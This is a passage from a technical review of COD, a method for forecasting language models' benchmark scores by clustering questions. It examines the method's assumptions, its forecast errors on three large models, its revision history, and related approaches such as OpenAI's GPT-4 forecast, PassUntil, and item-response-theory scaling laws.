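Xu and colleagues criticize other forecasting methods because answer loss on a benchmark is hard to predict, yet their theorem assumes that this loss follows a power law. Both can be true if the power law holds within a cluster but not across a whole benchmark.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) proves that adding power laws with different exponents does not produce another power law. A single power law fitted to the sum underestimates it at larger scales, so a forecast of answer loss made this way would be too optimistic.

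For example, suppose two questions both start with a loss of 2. Every hundredfold increase in compute divides the first question's loss by 10 and the second's by about 1.6. The average loss falls from 2 to 0.73 after the first increase, and a power law through those two values forecasts 0.27 after the second. The actual average is 0.41, because by then the second question accounts for nearly all the remaining loss.

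Clustering should help because questions that improve at different rates will usually have different difficulty vectors. The parameter $c$ also lets the curve flatten, which can offset part of the error. However, COD measures pass rates rather than answer loss, so its forecasts test the power law only indirectly.

### Several right answers, and written reasoning

The theorem also assumes that each question has one correct answer and that the model answers immediately. The pass rate equals $e^{-\ell}$ only if both assumptions hold.

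If a model writes "1/2" 30% of the time and "0.5" another 30%, and the scorer accepts both, its pass rate is 60%. But the answer loss calculated from "1/2" alone corresponds to a pass rate of 30%. Programming questions are a more extreme case, because many different programs can pass the same tests.

Written reasoning breaks the link in a similar way. Models normally work through problems from GSM8K and MATH before giving an answer, and they can reach the right answer by many routes. The pass rate is then a sum over all the possible pieces of reasoning $r$:

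$$p = \sum_r \Pr(r)\,\Pr(\text{correct answer} \mid r).$$

A model may give any one written solution a tiny probability, even if it solves the problem most of the time using different wording. For example, if a reference solution has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 80%, the probability of the whole solution is about $2 \times 10^{-10}$.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, measured how pass rates relate to the probability of a reference solution. They used Pythia, a family of openly available models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH. The two quantities were closely related, but the relationship was a power law with three fitted constants, whereas under COD's assumptions it would need none. The researchers found it unclear why one solution should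 be such a good guide when so many others are valid.

So there may well be a regular relationship between loss and success on these problems, but Theorem 1 does not explain it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, report that COD still forecasts reasonably well when models reason first, and leave the theory for future work. Good forecasts on GSM8K and MATH are therefore evidence that the curve has a useful shape, but they are not evidence that the derivation is right.

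### Guessing

The guessing correction counts some guesses twice. Suppose a model knows nothing about a question with four options and gives each a probability of 25%. It will be right 25% of the time. But the answer loss already reflects that 25%, so the formula gives

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.25 \approx 0.44.$$

To avoid this, $P$ would have to be the probability that the model knows the answer, which answer loss does not measure. The problem probably matters little in practice, because COD fits $g$ to the data instead of fixing it at one divided by the number of options.

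A fixed $g$ is a simplification. Xu and colleagues note that models can score by guessing only after they learn to answer with one of the allowed options. A very small model may therefore score below $g$. A somewhat better model may rule out two of four options and guess between the others, which raises its chance of answering correctly to 50%. On such questions, accuracy could rise once when models learn the format and again when they learn the subject, but COD's curve rises only once.

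### Why COD leaves out some multiple-choice tests

Many multiple-choice tests are scored using the probability that the model gives to each option, without the model writing anything. A question counts as correct if the right option has the highest probability. Xu and colleagues did not test COD on benchmarks scored this way. Some of their benchmarks contain multiple-choice questions, but the models have to write out their choice.

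Comparing probabilities is a problem because the result also depends on the wrong options. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, later published at the machine-learning conference ICML. A model gives the right option a probability of 40% on a question with four options. Its answer loss is the same however the other 60% is divided, but it scores 1 if each wrong option has 20% and 0 if one wrong option has all 60%.

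They then measured how much this matters, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly the models' results correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. That share fell to 40% when they divided the right option's probability by the total for all the listed options, and it fell further when they scored each answer as right or wrong.

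Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them is close to overtaking the right option, so these changes need not cancel out across questions. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question, but they found that these probabilities could vary by several orders of magnitude at the same probability for the right option.

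*Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) reports a similar split between loss and accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. As models grew, loss fell smoothly while accuracy stayed almost flat. In proportion to their starting values, loss improved about 48 times as much as accuracy.

This kind of scoring would also make COD's difficulty vectors much less informative. A model's probabilities for a given prompt are fixed, so all 100 attempts would produce the same result. Each model's pass rate on each question would be 0 or 1, with no gradual rise to fit.

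Sampling written answers reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, because with a top-p limit of 70%, the pass rate depends on how probability is divided among the wrong tokens as well as on answer loss. Suppose the right answer is a single token with a probability of 28%. If one wrong token has the other 72%, the limit excludes the right answer and the pass rate is 0. If three wrong tokens have 24% each, the limit excludes only one of them and the pass rate is about 37%, although answer loss is the same.

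### Similar results on small models, different results later

Even if all its assumptions held, Theorem 1 would apply only to questions that remain similar up to the target model's compute. COD can check similarity only on the small models.

Questions in a cluster can diverge somewhat without harming the forecast, because COD needs to forecast only their average. Suppose the largest small model has pass rates of 0.1% and 5% on two questions, which is close enough for COD to put them in the same cluster. If both losses follow power laws with $b = 0.3$ and no lower limit, then at 27 times the compute the pass rates are about 8% and 33%, with an average of 20%. A curve of the same form through the questions' average pass rates on the two largest small models also gives 20%.

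The danger is that questions may differ in ways that do not show up in the small models' results. In the worked forecast above, two possible curves for cluster B were within about a point of each other on all eight small models, but gave 59% and 50% for the target. Some questions could follow the first curve and others the second, and no clustering method could reliably separate them using those eight results.

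*Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) provides some evidence that questions with similar scores can move in opposite directions. It recorded 19,890 histories of models answering questions about images, each for one question and one series of models. Average accuracy was below 20% in about 31% of the histories. Among these, the probability of the right option rose by more than 5 points between the lowest and highest quarters of compute in 32% of cases, and fell by more than 5 points in 28%. COD would separate such questions better than grouping by average score, because a difficulty vector records the direction of change as well as the average. But it would miss any change of direction that happens beyond the largest small model.

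Such changes do happen on whole benchmarks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that accuracy had a simple, predictable relationship with loss on only 18 of them. On others, accuracy fell, reversed direction, showed no trend or jumped suddenly. The count of 18 somewhat understates how many tests a method like COD could fit, because it excludes S-shaped growth and COD's curve can follow a single rise. Still, no curve can forecast a reversal that has not yet begun. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews the wider research and concludes that better scoring methods can reduce this irregularity but not eliminate it.

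### Noise, radius and the number of data points

COD also has to judge similarity from noisy measurements. If all eight entries of a difficulty vector are near 50%, the typical errors of 0.05 from 100 attempts combine to

$$\sqrt{8} \times 0.05 \approx 0.14,$$

which is almost half of 0.3, the largest cluster radius that COD allows. Two questions with identical true pass rates would typically appear 0.2 apart.

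Testing three checkpoints reduces these figures to about 0.08 and 0.12. Most real vectors are less noisy than this, because pass rates near 0 or 100% vary less from sample to sample. The combined error is about 0.04 for the earlier example of a fairly hard question, whose pass rates rise from 0 to 34%.

Sampling noise therefore should not ruin the clusters, but questions in the same cluster differ by more than sampling noise alone would produce. In the earlier version of COD, the average distance between a question and the center of its cluster was 0.15 on MATH and 0.22 on MMLU-Pro.

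Averaging many questions gives each cluster a much steadier curve than any single question has, but each fit still has only eight points for four parameters. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues used up to 64 checkpoints to fit nearly the same formula, without the guessing floor, to GSM8K as a whole. Their parameters stabilized only when the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. COD extrapolates 27-fold, or about 1.4 orders of magnitude, which is within that range.

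Their fit also shows that an estimated ceiling can be very misleading. For a single attempt per problem, the parameter corresponding to $c$ was about 2, which implies that even unlimited compute would raise accuracy on GSM8K to only about 14%. Later models, trained on more and different data, solve most of the benchmark. COD requires $c$ to be below 1, so it would have rejected this curve.

Theorem 1 does not justify that limit or the other two. It requires only that $a$, $b$ and $c$ be positive, and changing the unit of compute changes what $a > 1$ rules out.

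## Forecast errors for three large models

Xu and colleagues tested COD on three models they trained themselves, so they could compare each forecast with the actual score. The first had 70 billion parameters, the second was the same model after further training on selected text, and the third had a different architecture. COD's forecasts for the first model were off by 1.55 percentage points on average, and the errors for the other two were larger.

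### The main test

The first target trained on 8.0 trillion tokens. Its training compute, which is FLOPs per token times tokens, was about 27 times that of the 12-billion model, the largest of the eight small ones:

$$\frac{475.1 \times 10^9 \times 8.012 \times 10^{12}}{91.6 \times 10^9 \times 1.544 \times 10^{12}} = \frac{3.81 \times 10^{24}}{1.41 \times 10^{23}} \approx 27.$$

Put another way, the target had about five times as much text and did about five times as much computation on each token.

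All nine models were trained on text from the same private collection, which is multilingual and gives extra weight to science, programming and general knowledge. Their architectures are almost the same. One difference is in attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier tokens. The 7-, 12- and 70-billion-parameter models use a memory-saving form, while the six smallest use the ordinary form. This probably has little effect on scores, but it means the small models are not exact scaled-down versions of the target.

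The test covered eight benchmarks. Xu and colleagues did not train the models to follow instructions first, because even a little such training can change benchmark scores a lot.

| Benchmark | Subject | Questions | Solved examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School-level math word problems | 1,319 | 8 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 5,000 | 4 |
| BBH | Difficult reasoning problems | 6,511 | 3 |
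| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 17,944 | 5 |
| MBPP | Short programming problems | 500 | 3 |
| AGIEval | Exams written for people | 8,063 | 5 |
| DROP | Reading comprehension | 9,536 | 3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Professional and academic knowledge | 12,032 | 5 |

The next table gives each method's final error, the absolute difference in percentage points between the forecast and the target model's actual score on the whole benchmark. The four baselines, described at the start, are a direct fit of accuracy against compute, a direct fit of pass rate against compute, the curve with several breaks (BNSL), and the method that uses training loss as an intermediate step.

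| Benchmark | COD | Exponential | Pass rate | BNSL | Loss-intermediate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.68 | 4.00 | 6.71 | 4.23 | 9.39 |
| MATH | 0.79 | 3.86 | 8.80 | 5.88 | 6.95 |
| BBH | 0.47 | 0.64 | 3.51 | 13.05 | 2.33 |
| TriviaQA | 1.97 | 0.68 | 4.00 | 5.86 | 5.81 |
| MBPP | 2.42 | 1.75 | 7.34 | 2.55 | 5.52 |
| AGIEval | 1.64 | 6.00 | 6.78 | 0.82 | 1.41 |
| DROP | 1.05 | 4.11 | 0.26 | 1.53 | 5.37 |
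| MMLU-Pro | 1.39 | 3.72 | 2.74 | 7.42 | 5.55 |
| Mean | 1.55 | 3.10 | 5.02 | 5.17 | 5.29 |
| Maximum | 2.68 | 6.00 | 8.80 | 13.05 | 9.39 |

COD has the smallest error on only four of the eight benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH, BBH and MMLU-Pro. The exponential fit does better on TriviaQA and MBPP, BNSL and the loss-intermediate method do better on AGIEval, and the pass-rate fit does better on DROP. The exponential fit's lead on MBPP means little because it amounts to about three of the benchmark's 500 questions, whereas its lead on TriviaQA amounts to about 230 questions. The pass-rate fit's lead on DROP is also less clear, because its error is measured on the pass rate, a slightly different quantity from the accuracy that the other methods forecast.

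COD's main advantage is avoiding large misses. Xu and colleagues count a forecast as accurate if it is within 2 points and invalid if it is off by more than 5. Six of COD's eight forecasts are accurate and none is invalid. The exponential fit has three accurate forecasts and one invalid one. The pass-rate fit and BNSL each have four invalid forecasts, and the loss-intermediate method has six.

A developer could not have matched this accuracy by switching between baselines. Even choosing the best of the four for each benchmark in hindsight would have given an average error of 1.84 points.

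The loss-intermediate method has the highest mean error of the baselines, but BNSL has the largest single error, 13 points on BBH. Without BBH, BNSL's mean error would fall from 5.17 to 4.04. The loss-intermediate method has no such outlier and is off by more than 5 points on most benchmarks, so dropping its worst result would lower its mean less.

On MATH and MMLU-Pro, it was hard to tell whether scores would rise faster or level off beyond the small models. The loss-intermediate curve leveled off too early, while COD's predictions were within 1.4 points on both benchmarks. On BBH, the exponential curve came within 0.64 points of the target, but it fitted the small models' scores poorly, so its accuracy may be partly luck. COD's combined curve, which has several phases, fitted those scores much more closely.

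### Guessing from an existing model

An even simpler forecast is that the target will score the same as an existing model of similar size. Xu and colleagues don't use this forecast as a baseline, but readers can easily check it because they list the scores of Qwen2-72B, COD's anchor model, next to the target's.

| Benchmark | Target's score (%) | Qwen2-72B's score (%) | Gap | COD's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
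| GSM8K | 88.55 | 88.63 | 0.08 | 2.68 |
| MATH | 48.02 | 53.08 | 5.06 | 0.79 |
| BBH | 81.69 | 80.10 | 1.59 | 0.47 |
| TriviaQA | 80.66 | 84.23 | 3.57 | 1.97 |
| MBPP | 68.00 | 71.60 | 3.60 | 2.42 |
| AGIEval | 58.20 | 64.16 | 5.96 | 1.64 |
| DROP | 76.82 | 77.56 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| MMLU-Pro | 57.28 | 56.93 | 0.35 | 1.39 |
| Mean | 69.90 | 72.04 | 2.62 | 1.55 |

Copying Qwen2-72B's scores would have given an average error of 2.62 points, lower than any of the four baselines achieved. The largest error, 5.96 points, would also have been slightly smaller than theirs. So the baselines are easy to beat, at least when the target resembles an existing model.

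COD still does better overall than copying the anchor's scores, and it does not simply reproduce them. The two models are 6 points apart on AGIEval, but COD missed the target's score by 1.64 points. They are 5 points apart on MATH, and COD missed by less than 1. Copying is more accurate on GSM8K, DROP and MMLU-Pro, where the two models score nearly the same.

Copying worked well partly because ByteDance's model happened to end up so close to Alibaba's, which could not have been known in advance. A developer with weaker training text could have been much further off. A developer building a model much larger than any before it would have nothing to copy and no anchor of the right size, so COD's error without an anchor is more relevant there. That error averaged 2.65 points with a maximum of 4.98, compared with 3.10 and 6.00 for the exponential fit. This is a much smaller improvement than in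 the headline figures.

### A mixture-of-experts model

The second architecture was a mixture of experts, which contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The target model uses 32 billion parameters per token. The models in the main test are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token.

Xu and colleagues forecast this model's scores using the clusters they had already computed from the small dense models. If clusters are a property of the benchmark, as they argue, reusing them should not make the forecasts much less accurate.

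COD's average error over seven benchmarks was 3.11 points, twice its average in the main test. Its largest error was 8.11 points, three times the largest in the main test and well above the 5-point limit for a valid forecast. The other six errors averaged about 2.3 points, so most of the forecasts were still fairly close. However, the case for COD in the main test rested on its having no large errors, which was not true here.

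In an earlier version of the paper, Xu and colleagues wrote that they expected similar results for mixture-of-experts models, but the forecasts were clearly worse. The two averages are not enough to determine whether the borrowed clusters or the architecture itself caused the extra error. Repeating the forecast with clusters computed from small mixture-of-experts models would help distinguish these causes. For now, a developer who borrows clusters from a different kind of model should expect errors closer to 3 points than to 1.5.

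### The 70-billion model after continued pretraining

Many developers save their best text for the end of pretraining and lower the learning rate while the model trains on it. This stage, called continued pretraining, can raise scores substantially, so a forecast for the model before that stage is a poor guide to the released model's scores.

Xu and colleagues therefore trained the 70-billion-parameter model on another 1.0 trillion tokens, about an eighth of its earlier training data. They extended each small model's training by the same proportion and fitted new curves to the resulting scores, but kept the old clusters. They evaluated only the last checkpoint of each model, so these measurements are probably noisier than the three-checkpoint averages in the main test.

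| Benchmark | Score before (%) | Score after (%) | COD's forecast (%) | Forecast minus actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.55 | 91.81 | 93.10 | +1.29 |
| MATH | 48.02 | 52.68 | 56.35 | +3.67 |
| BBH | 81.69 | 85.32 | 83.05 | −2.27 |
| TriviaQA | 80.66 | 84.05 | 79.29 | −4.76 |
| MBPP | 68.00 | 73.20 | 72.42 | −0.78 |
| AGIEval | 58.20 | 64.18 | 63.22 | −0.96 |
| DROP | 76.82 | 81.39 | 82.34 | +0.95 |
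| MMLU-Pro | 57.28 | 59.34 | 62.11 | +2.77 |

The average absolute error is 2.18 points. Four forecasts are too high and four too low, and the errors nearly cancel. COD's forecasts average 73.99%, and the actual scores average 74.00%. Such a close match is surely a coincidence, but because errors in opposite directions cancel, the error in a forecast of the average score can be much smaller than the errors on individual benchmarks.

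Continued pretraining raised the target's scores by 4.1 points on average, so COD's typical error is about half the size of the change. That is useful, though on two benchmarks COD did worse than a forecast of no change at all. It expected MMLU-Pro to rise by almost 5 points when it rose by 2, and it put TriviaQA below the score that the target already had. (A forecast of no change does require the target's earlier scores, which COD does not use.)

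Xu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the misses on MATH and TriviaQA. First, the new text may be closely related to some benchmarks. A modest amount of mathematical text can raise mathematics scores a lot, which makes the small models' scores volatile and harder to extrapolate. This fits MATH, where COD forecast a gain of 8.3 points and the actual gain was 4.7.

The second explanation is that the new text may be skewed in a way that does not help with benchmarks such as TriviaQA. This is wrong for the large model, whose TriviaQA score rose by 3.4 points, but it could be right for the small models. If their scores stayed flat or fell, COD could not have predicted the large model's gain from them, which would explain why its forecast was too low. Perhaps only a large model can retain many of the extra facts in a short stretch of training, but we cannot determine that from the large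 model's scores alone.

### Targets of about 10 billion parameters

COD also does poorly for targets of around 10 billion parameters, where the small models are too weak to show clear trends on many questions. Xu and colleagues say methods that extrapolate each question separately, such as the one from Hu and colleagues, tend to be more reliable for such targets.

The forecast errors depend on how much the small models can already do, not on how far the forecast extrapolates. Going from their 1.9-billion-parameter model to their 12-billion-parameter one multiplies compute by about 31, close to the factor of 27 in the main test.

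Xu and colleagues regard this as a minor limitation because developers mainly want forecasts for much larger models. But it also makes COD harder to test in advance. Before relying on COD for a 70-billion-parameter model, a careful developer would want to try it on an existing model, such as the 12-billion one, using only the models smaller than it. A poor result could mean that COD does not suit the developer's models or benchmarks, or only that the test model was too small.

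### How the headline figure changed

Xu and colleagues posted the first preprint on 24 February 2025 and revised it on 23 May and 11 October 2025. The abstract of the October version gives an average error of 1.36 percentage points of accuracy. The March 2026 version gives 1.55 percentage points.

The average error of 1.36 points in the preprint's abstract does not match the preprint's own tables, so the rise to 1.55 does not mean that the method got worse. The tables give an average of 1.63 points when the anchor is a private mixture-of-experts model trained on the same kind of text as the target, and 1.59 when it is Qwen2-72B. Both averages are consistent with the errors for the eight benchmarks. The 1.36 may be a typing mistake, since it is 1.63 with two digits swapped, or it may be left over from an older set of results.

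The average of 1.59 may be slightly off. In that row, TriviaQA and MMLU-Pro both have errors of 1.04 points, and in the row for COD without an anchor, both have errors of 1.68. These matches to the second decimal suggest that someone copied one column into the other.

The current mean error of 1.55 is most fairly compared with the earlier 1.59, because both use Qwen2-72B. After the earlier result, Xu and colleagues replaced the polynomial mapping with a spline. The mean error hardly changed, and the maximum rose slightly, from 2.56 to 2.68.

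Stable averages can hide large changes in the forecasts themselves. The preprint also contains forecasts for the 70-billion model after continued pretraining, with the same actual scores as in the current version:

| Benchmark | Preprint's forecast (%) | Current forecast (%) | Actual score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.88 | 93.10 | 91.81 |
| MATH | 49.29 | 56.35 | 52.68 |

The forecast for MATH rose by 7 points, but its error barely changed, from 3.39 to 3.67, because the old forecast was too low and the new one is too high by about the same amount. The forecast for GSM8K moved by 6 points, mostly in the right direction. Forecasts for the other six benchmarks moved by less than 2 points each, and the mean error for all eight fell only from 2.33 to 2.18. So for some benchmarks, in this case the two on mathematics, revising the method can shift a forecast by more than COD's typical error.

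### Limits of the test design

All these results come from one company, which used its own models, training text and evaluation code. Outsiders cannot rerun the forecasts or check whether the benchmark questions had leaked into the training text.

The 23 forecasts for the three targets also amount to fewer than 23 independent tests. The targets come from only two large training runs, because one target is the 70-billion model after further training. Forecasts for different benchmarks are also related, since if the 70-billion run had gone unusually well, most of its scores would have risen together and every method would have looked too pessimistic. COD's average error over all 23 forecasts is 2.2 points, a better guide to what a new user should expect than 1.55.

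With so few tests, luck could explain part of COD's lead. It beat the exponential fit on six of the eight benchmarks in the main test. If the two methods were equally good and the benchmarks were independent, COD would win at least six out of eight about 14% of the time. The sizes of the differences are better evidence for COD, since its four largest wins were by 2.3 to 4.4 points and its two losses were by 0.7 and 1.3. Its leads over the other three baselines were larger.

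The 70-billion-parameter model was trained only once, because a second run would have taken roughly another 4 million GPU-hours. Training on the same text in a different random order would have produced somewhat different scores, so a single run can't show how much of a 1.5-point error any method could have avoided. Retraining a few of the small models would take less compute, and repeating the forecast many times on random selections of the questions would need no new training. Either check would put a range around each forecast.

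A more serious weakness is that Xu and colleagues published no forecast before the target's scores were known. COD has seven settings and several steps that could have been designed differently, and the researchers could see how each choice affected the error on the 70-billion model. In the preprint, for instance, they compared four curves for the conversion step by their errors on a large model whose scores they already had. Even researchers acting in good faith will tend to understate the error to expect on the next model if they try several reasonable options and keep one that works well. The mixture-of-experts result is consistent with this, though the change of architecture could also explain it.

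The baselines may have received less attention than COD. Xu and colleagues added the anchor's scores to two of them, which lowered BNSL's average error to 3.60 and left the exponential fit's at about 3.1. COD's average error was still lower in this fairer comparison. But both baselines treat the anchor as one more point on the compute curve, as if it had been trained with the same recipe as the small models. Llama 3's developers used older models to fit only the relation between answer loss and accuracy, and none of COD's four baselines does that.

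Searches for the paper's title turned up no independent replication and no later forecast by another group using COD, but the searches were not exhaustive. A replication would need a family of models that share a recipe and reach well beyond 12 billion parameters. The largest model in Pythia, the open family that Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues used, has 12 billion parameters, about the size at which COD is already known to perform poorly.

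## Forecasts that group questions differently or fit them one by one

Methods before COD also forecast scores by separating easy questions from hard ones. OpenAI used one for GPT-4 in 2023, and two academic groups published their own before COD's first preprint in February 2025. One of those groups fitted a curve to every question.

### OpenAI's difficulty buckets

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For each problem, a model writes a Python function, which counts as correct if it passes every test. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six buckets according to how well smaller models did on them. It then extrapolated an approximate power law:

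$$-\mathbb{E}_P[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))] = \alpha C^{-k}.$$

Here $P$ is a set of problems, $\mathbb{E}_P$ is the average over that set, and $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants. The smaller models used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the pass rates, whereas COD averages the pass rates themselves. Averaging logarithms avoids the gap in COD's derivation between the average pass rate and the pass rate at average loss. But the logarithm of zero is infinite, so a single problem that a model never solves would make the average infinite. OpenAI therefore chose problems and models so that every model solved every problem at least once in a large number of attempts.

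OpenAI plotted the result for the third-easiest bucket, where the forecast was very accurate. It says the forecasts for the other five were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest bucket. It gives no error figures. The forecast may have missed there because the formula has no ceiling below 100%. If it forecasts a pass rate of 99.9% and a few ambiguous problems keep the actual rate at 97%, the logarithm of the pass rate is off by a factor of 30. COD's parameter $c$ allows for such a ceiling.

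None of this is a forecast of the HumanEval score. The 15 missing problems are 9% of the benchmark, so they alone could move the score by up to 9 percentage points. An average of logarithms also does not determine an average pass rate. Two problems with pass rates of 50% have the same average logarithm as two with 100% and 25%, but the first pair averages 50% and the second 62.5%. GPT-4 scored 67% on HumanEval, and OpenAI published no forecast of that number. Xu and colleagues make the same criticism, and COD's subset-to-full mapping is meant to address it by turning a forecast for a subset of questions into one for the full benchmark.

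OpenAI's test was stricter than COD's in one respect. OpenAI registered its forecasts before GPT-4 finished training, using only information available before training began, so it could not adjust the method to fit a known result. It also extrapolated at least 1,000-fold, compared with 27-fold for COD. But outsiders cannot check the work because OpenAI kept the models and most details of the method private. OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts for more capabilities before future training runs.

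### A separate curve for every question

Seven months later, in October 2023, Hu and colleagues posted PassUntil, which they described as the first open attempt to study the predictability that OpenAI had reported. PassUntil keeps sampling answers to a question until $r$ of them are correct. If that takes $K$ attempts, the estimated pass rate is

$$\frac{r}{K}.$$

A question that needs 5,000 attempts for one success gets an estimate of 0.02%. Easy questions need only a few attempts, so most of the sampling goes to hard ones. Hu and colleagues set $r$ to 1 or 2 and gave up after 10,000 attempts on HumanEval and 100,000 on their other benchmarks.

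They show that $r/K$ is the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the pass rate that makes the observed result most probable. But this estimate tends to be too high when $r$ is this small. If the true pass rate is 1% and $r = 1$, the estimates average 4.7%, because an early success produces a very large value. With $r = 2$, they average 1.9%. Hu and colleagues may have avoided much of this bias in practice. The pass rates they list for two example problems are all multiples of 1/1,600, which suggests that they made a fixed 1,600 attempts on each.

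The two examples come from HumanEval and show why they fitted questions separately. The pass rate on the easier problem rose from 0.4% for the smallest model, with 0.03 billion parameters, to 80% for the 1.5-billion model. On the harder one, the three smallest models never succeeded and the 1.5-billion model reached 0.8%. For each question $s$, the method fits

$$p_s(N) = e^{-c_s N^{-\alpha_s}},$$

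where $N$ is the number of parameters, and then averages the extrapolated pass rates over all questions.

Hard questions often have too few non-zero pass rates for this fit. For those questions, Hu and colleagues used the loss on a reference answer, which they could measure even when a model never succeeded. They used the easier questions to estimate how loss relates to pass rate, then extrapolated each hard question's loss to the target model and converted it to a pass rate. The slope of the relation was about 0.22 on HumanEval and 0.96 on a set of questions about dates, so each benchmark needs its own conversion.

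They tested the method on models with 2.4 billion parameters, using six smaller models trained the same way. One series was trained only on code and the other on a mix of code and ordinary text.

| Benchmark | Training text | Actual pass rate (%) | One curve for the benchmark (%) | One curve per question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 5.990 | 6.550 | 5.987 |
| HumanEval | Mixed | 4.279 | 5.191 | 4.402 |
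| Date Understanding | Mixed | 0.346 | 0.377 | 0.352 |
| Emoji Movie | Mixed | 0.261 | 0.238 | 0.311 |

The paper's best-known claim, a deviation of 0.05%, comes from the first row. That is a relative error, equal to 0.003 percentage points, and such a close match must be partly luck. The same method was off by 2.9% on HumanEval with the other series. On Emoji Movie, which asks for a film's title from a row of emojis, its forecast was 19% too high and worse than a single curve's. That test had only 41 questions and an average pass rate near a quarter of a percent, so a few questions could decide the result.

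Fitting questions separately was still more accurate in three rows out of four, and in those rows it cut the error by a factor of five or more. But the test was also easy because the 2.4-billion-parameter model used only 2.5 times the compute of the largest small model, estimated by multiplying parameters by training tokens. And because every score was below 6%, all eight forecasts in the table fall within one percentage point of the truth. COD's errors are for scores between 48% and 89%, so the two methods' headline figures aren't comparable.

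Hu and colleagues also found benchmarks that do not follow the formula. They examined eight sets of puzzles in which a model must learn an unusual pattern from examples, such as rewriting dates in an odd format. On five sets, pass rates rose faster and faster relative to the curve, so a forecast from the smaller models would have been too low. They proposed that a large model may contain several mechanisms for solving the same problem, with a faster-improving one taking over as the model grows. They fitted a curve based on this idea to existing results but did not use it to forecast.

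### What sampling until success costs

Xu and colleagues object that PassUntil's sampling takes a prohibitive amount of compute. That depends on the size of the models and the length of the answers. Assuming 200 tokens per answer, a question that a model fails 100,000 times uses 20 million tokens, and 1,000 such questions use 20 billion. If a training token takes three times as much compute as a sampled one, this sampling takes about 22% of the compute used to train Hu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model. For ByteDance's 12-billion-parameter model, which trained on far more text, it takes only 0.4% of the training compute. That share rises to 11% if the model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, and this covers just one model and one set of hard questions.

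For short answers, a large developer could therefore run many more than the 100 attempts per checkpoint that COD uses. The extra attempts matter most when the small models are weak, because COD would almost always miss a pass rate of one in ten thousand, which PassUntil can measure. This could explain why Xu and colleagues consider PassUntil more robust than COD for targets of around 10 billion parameters, but they give no figures, and Hu and colleagues had not tried targets that large.

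COD's main test also doesn't show which approach is better for a 70-billion-parameter model. The baseline modeled on PassUntil apparently fitted one curve to each whole benchmark, so its average error of 5.02 points isn't evidence against fitting questions one by one.

### Single-question curves with a shared measure of ability

A curve fitted to one question relies only on that question's noisy results. OpenAI noted that performance on an individual HumanEval problem sometimes gets worse with scale, which is a good reason to group questions. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) dealt with the noise by linking the questions' curves together.

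They borrowed item response theory, a set of statistical models from human testing. It gives each test-taker an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $z$. A further number, the discrimination $d$, describes how sharply success on the question rises with ability. The probability of a right answer is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d(\theta - z)}}, \qquad \theta = a \log C + b.$$

Every question has its own S-shaped curve, but all the curves depend on compute through the same $\theta$, so results on one question help forecast the others.

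Truong and colleagues used 37,682 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks and 6,612 checkpoints of models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters. The models were trained on 25 different mixtures of text. The researchers estimated the questions' difficulty and discrimination from models trained on five of the mixtures. For models trained on the other 20, they needed only 50 questions per benchmark to estimate ability. They then checked how often the forecasts correctly picked the better of two mixtures at 1 billion parameters. This tests ranking, so it gives no error in percentage points to compare with COD's.

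Using probabilities instead of right-or-wrong results, the method matched the best conventional fit on three benchmarks and beat it on four. It found no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which Truong and colleagues attribute to the questions being too alike. The standard deviation of difficulty was 0.19 on BoolQ, compared with 0.55 on ARC Challenge, and a test whose questions are all equally hard is a poor measure of a model's ability. COD, by contrast, benefits from similar questions within a cluster because it fits one curve to all of them.

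The method can also forecast a model's results on hard questions from its results on easy ones. Truong and colleagues estimated each model's ability on the easier half of a benchmark and predicted its results on the harder half without using its answers there. They also predicted results on ARC Challenge from ability estimated on ARC Easy. But the method needs earlier models' answers to the hard questions to estimate their difficulty, so it suits established benchmarks and can't help with a new one that is beyond every existing model.

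### Slice-and-Sandwich

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, wanted to forecast a sudden rise in accuracy from models that show no sign of one. They tested 56 public models from families such as Pythia, Llama and Qwen on multiple-choice benchmarks, and scored each answer by

$$-(p - 1)^2,$$

where $p$ is the right option's probability divided by the total probability of all the listed options. A perfect answer scores 0 and a confidently wrong one scores close to −1. A question's difficulty is its average score over all models below the point where accuracy takes off.

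One study of six benchmarks with sudden rises in accuracy found that scores on easy and hard questions tended to move in opposite directions as compute increased. Scores on easy questions improved, got worse, then improved again, while scores on hard ones got worse before they improved. The trends roughly canceled out in the average until both pointed upward, which would explain why accuracy stays flat and then climbs.

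Their forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, has four steps:

1. Sort the questions by difficulty and cut them into equal thirds.
2. Using only models below the takeoff point, fit a polynomial of degree 5 in log compute to the easy third's scores and one of degree 2 to the hard third's.
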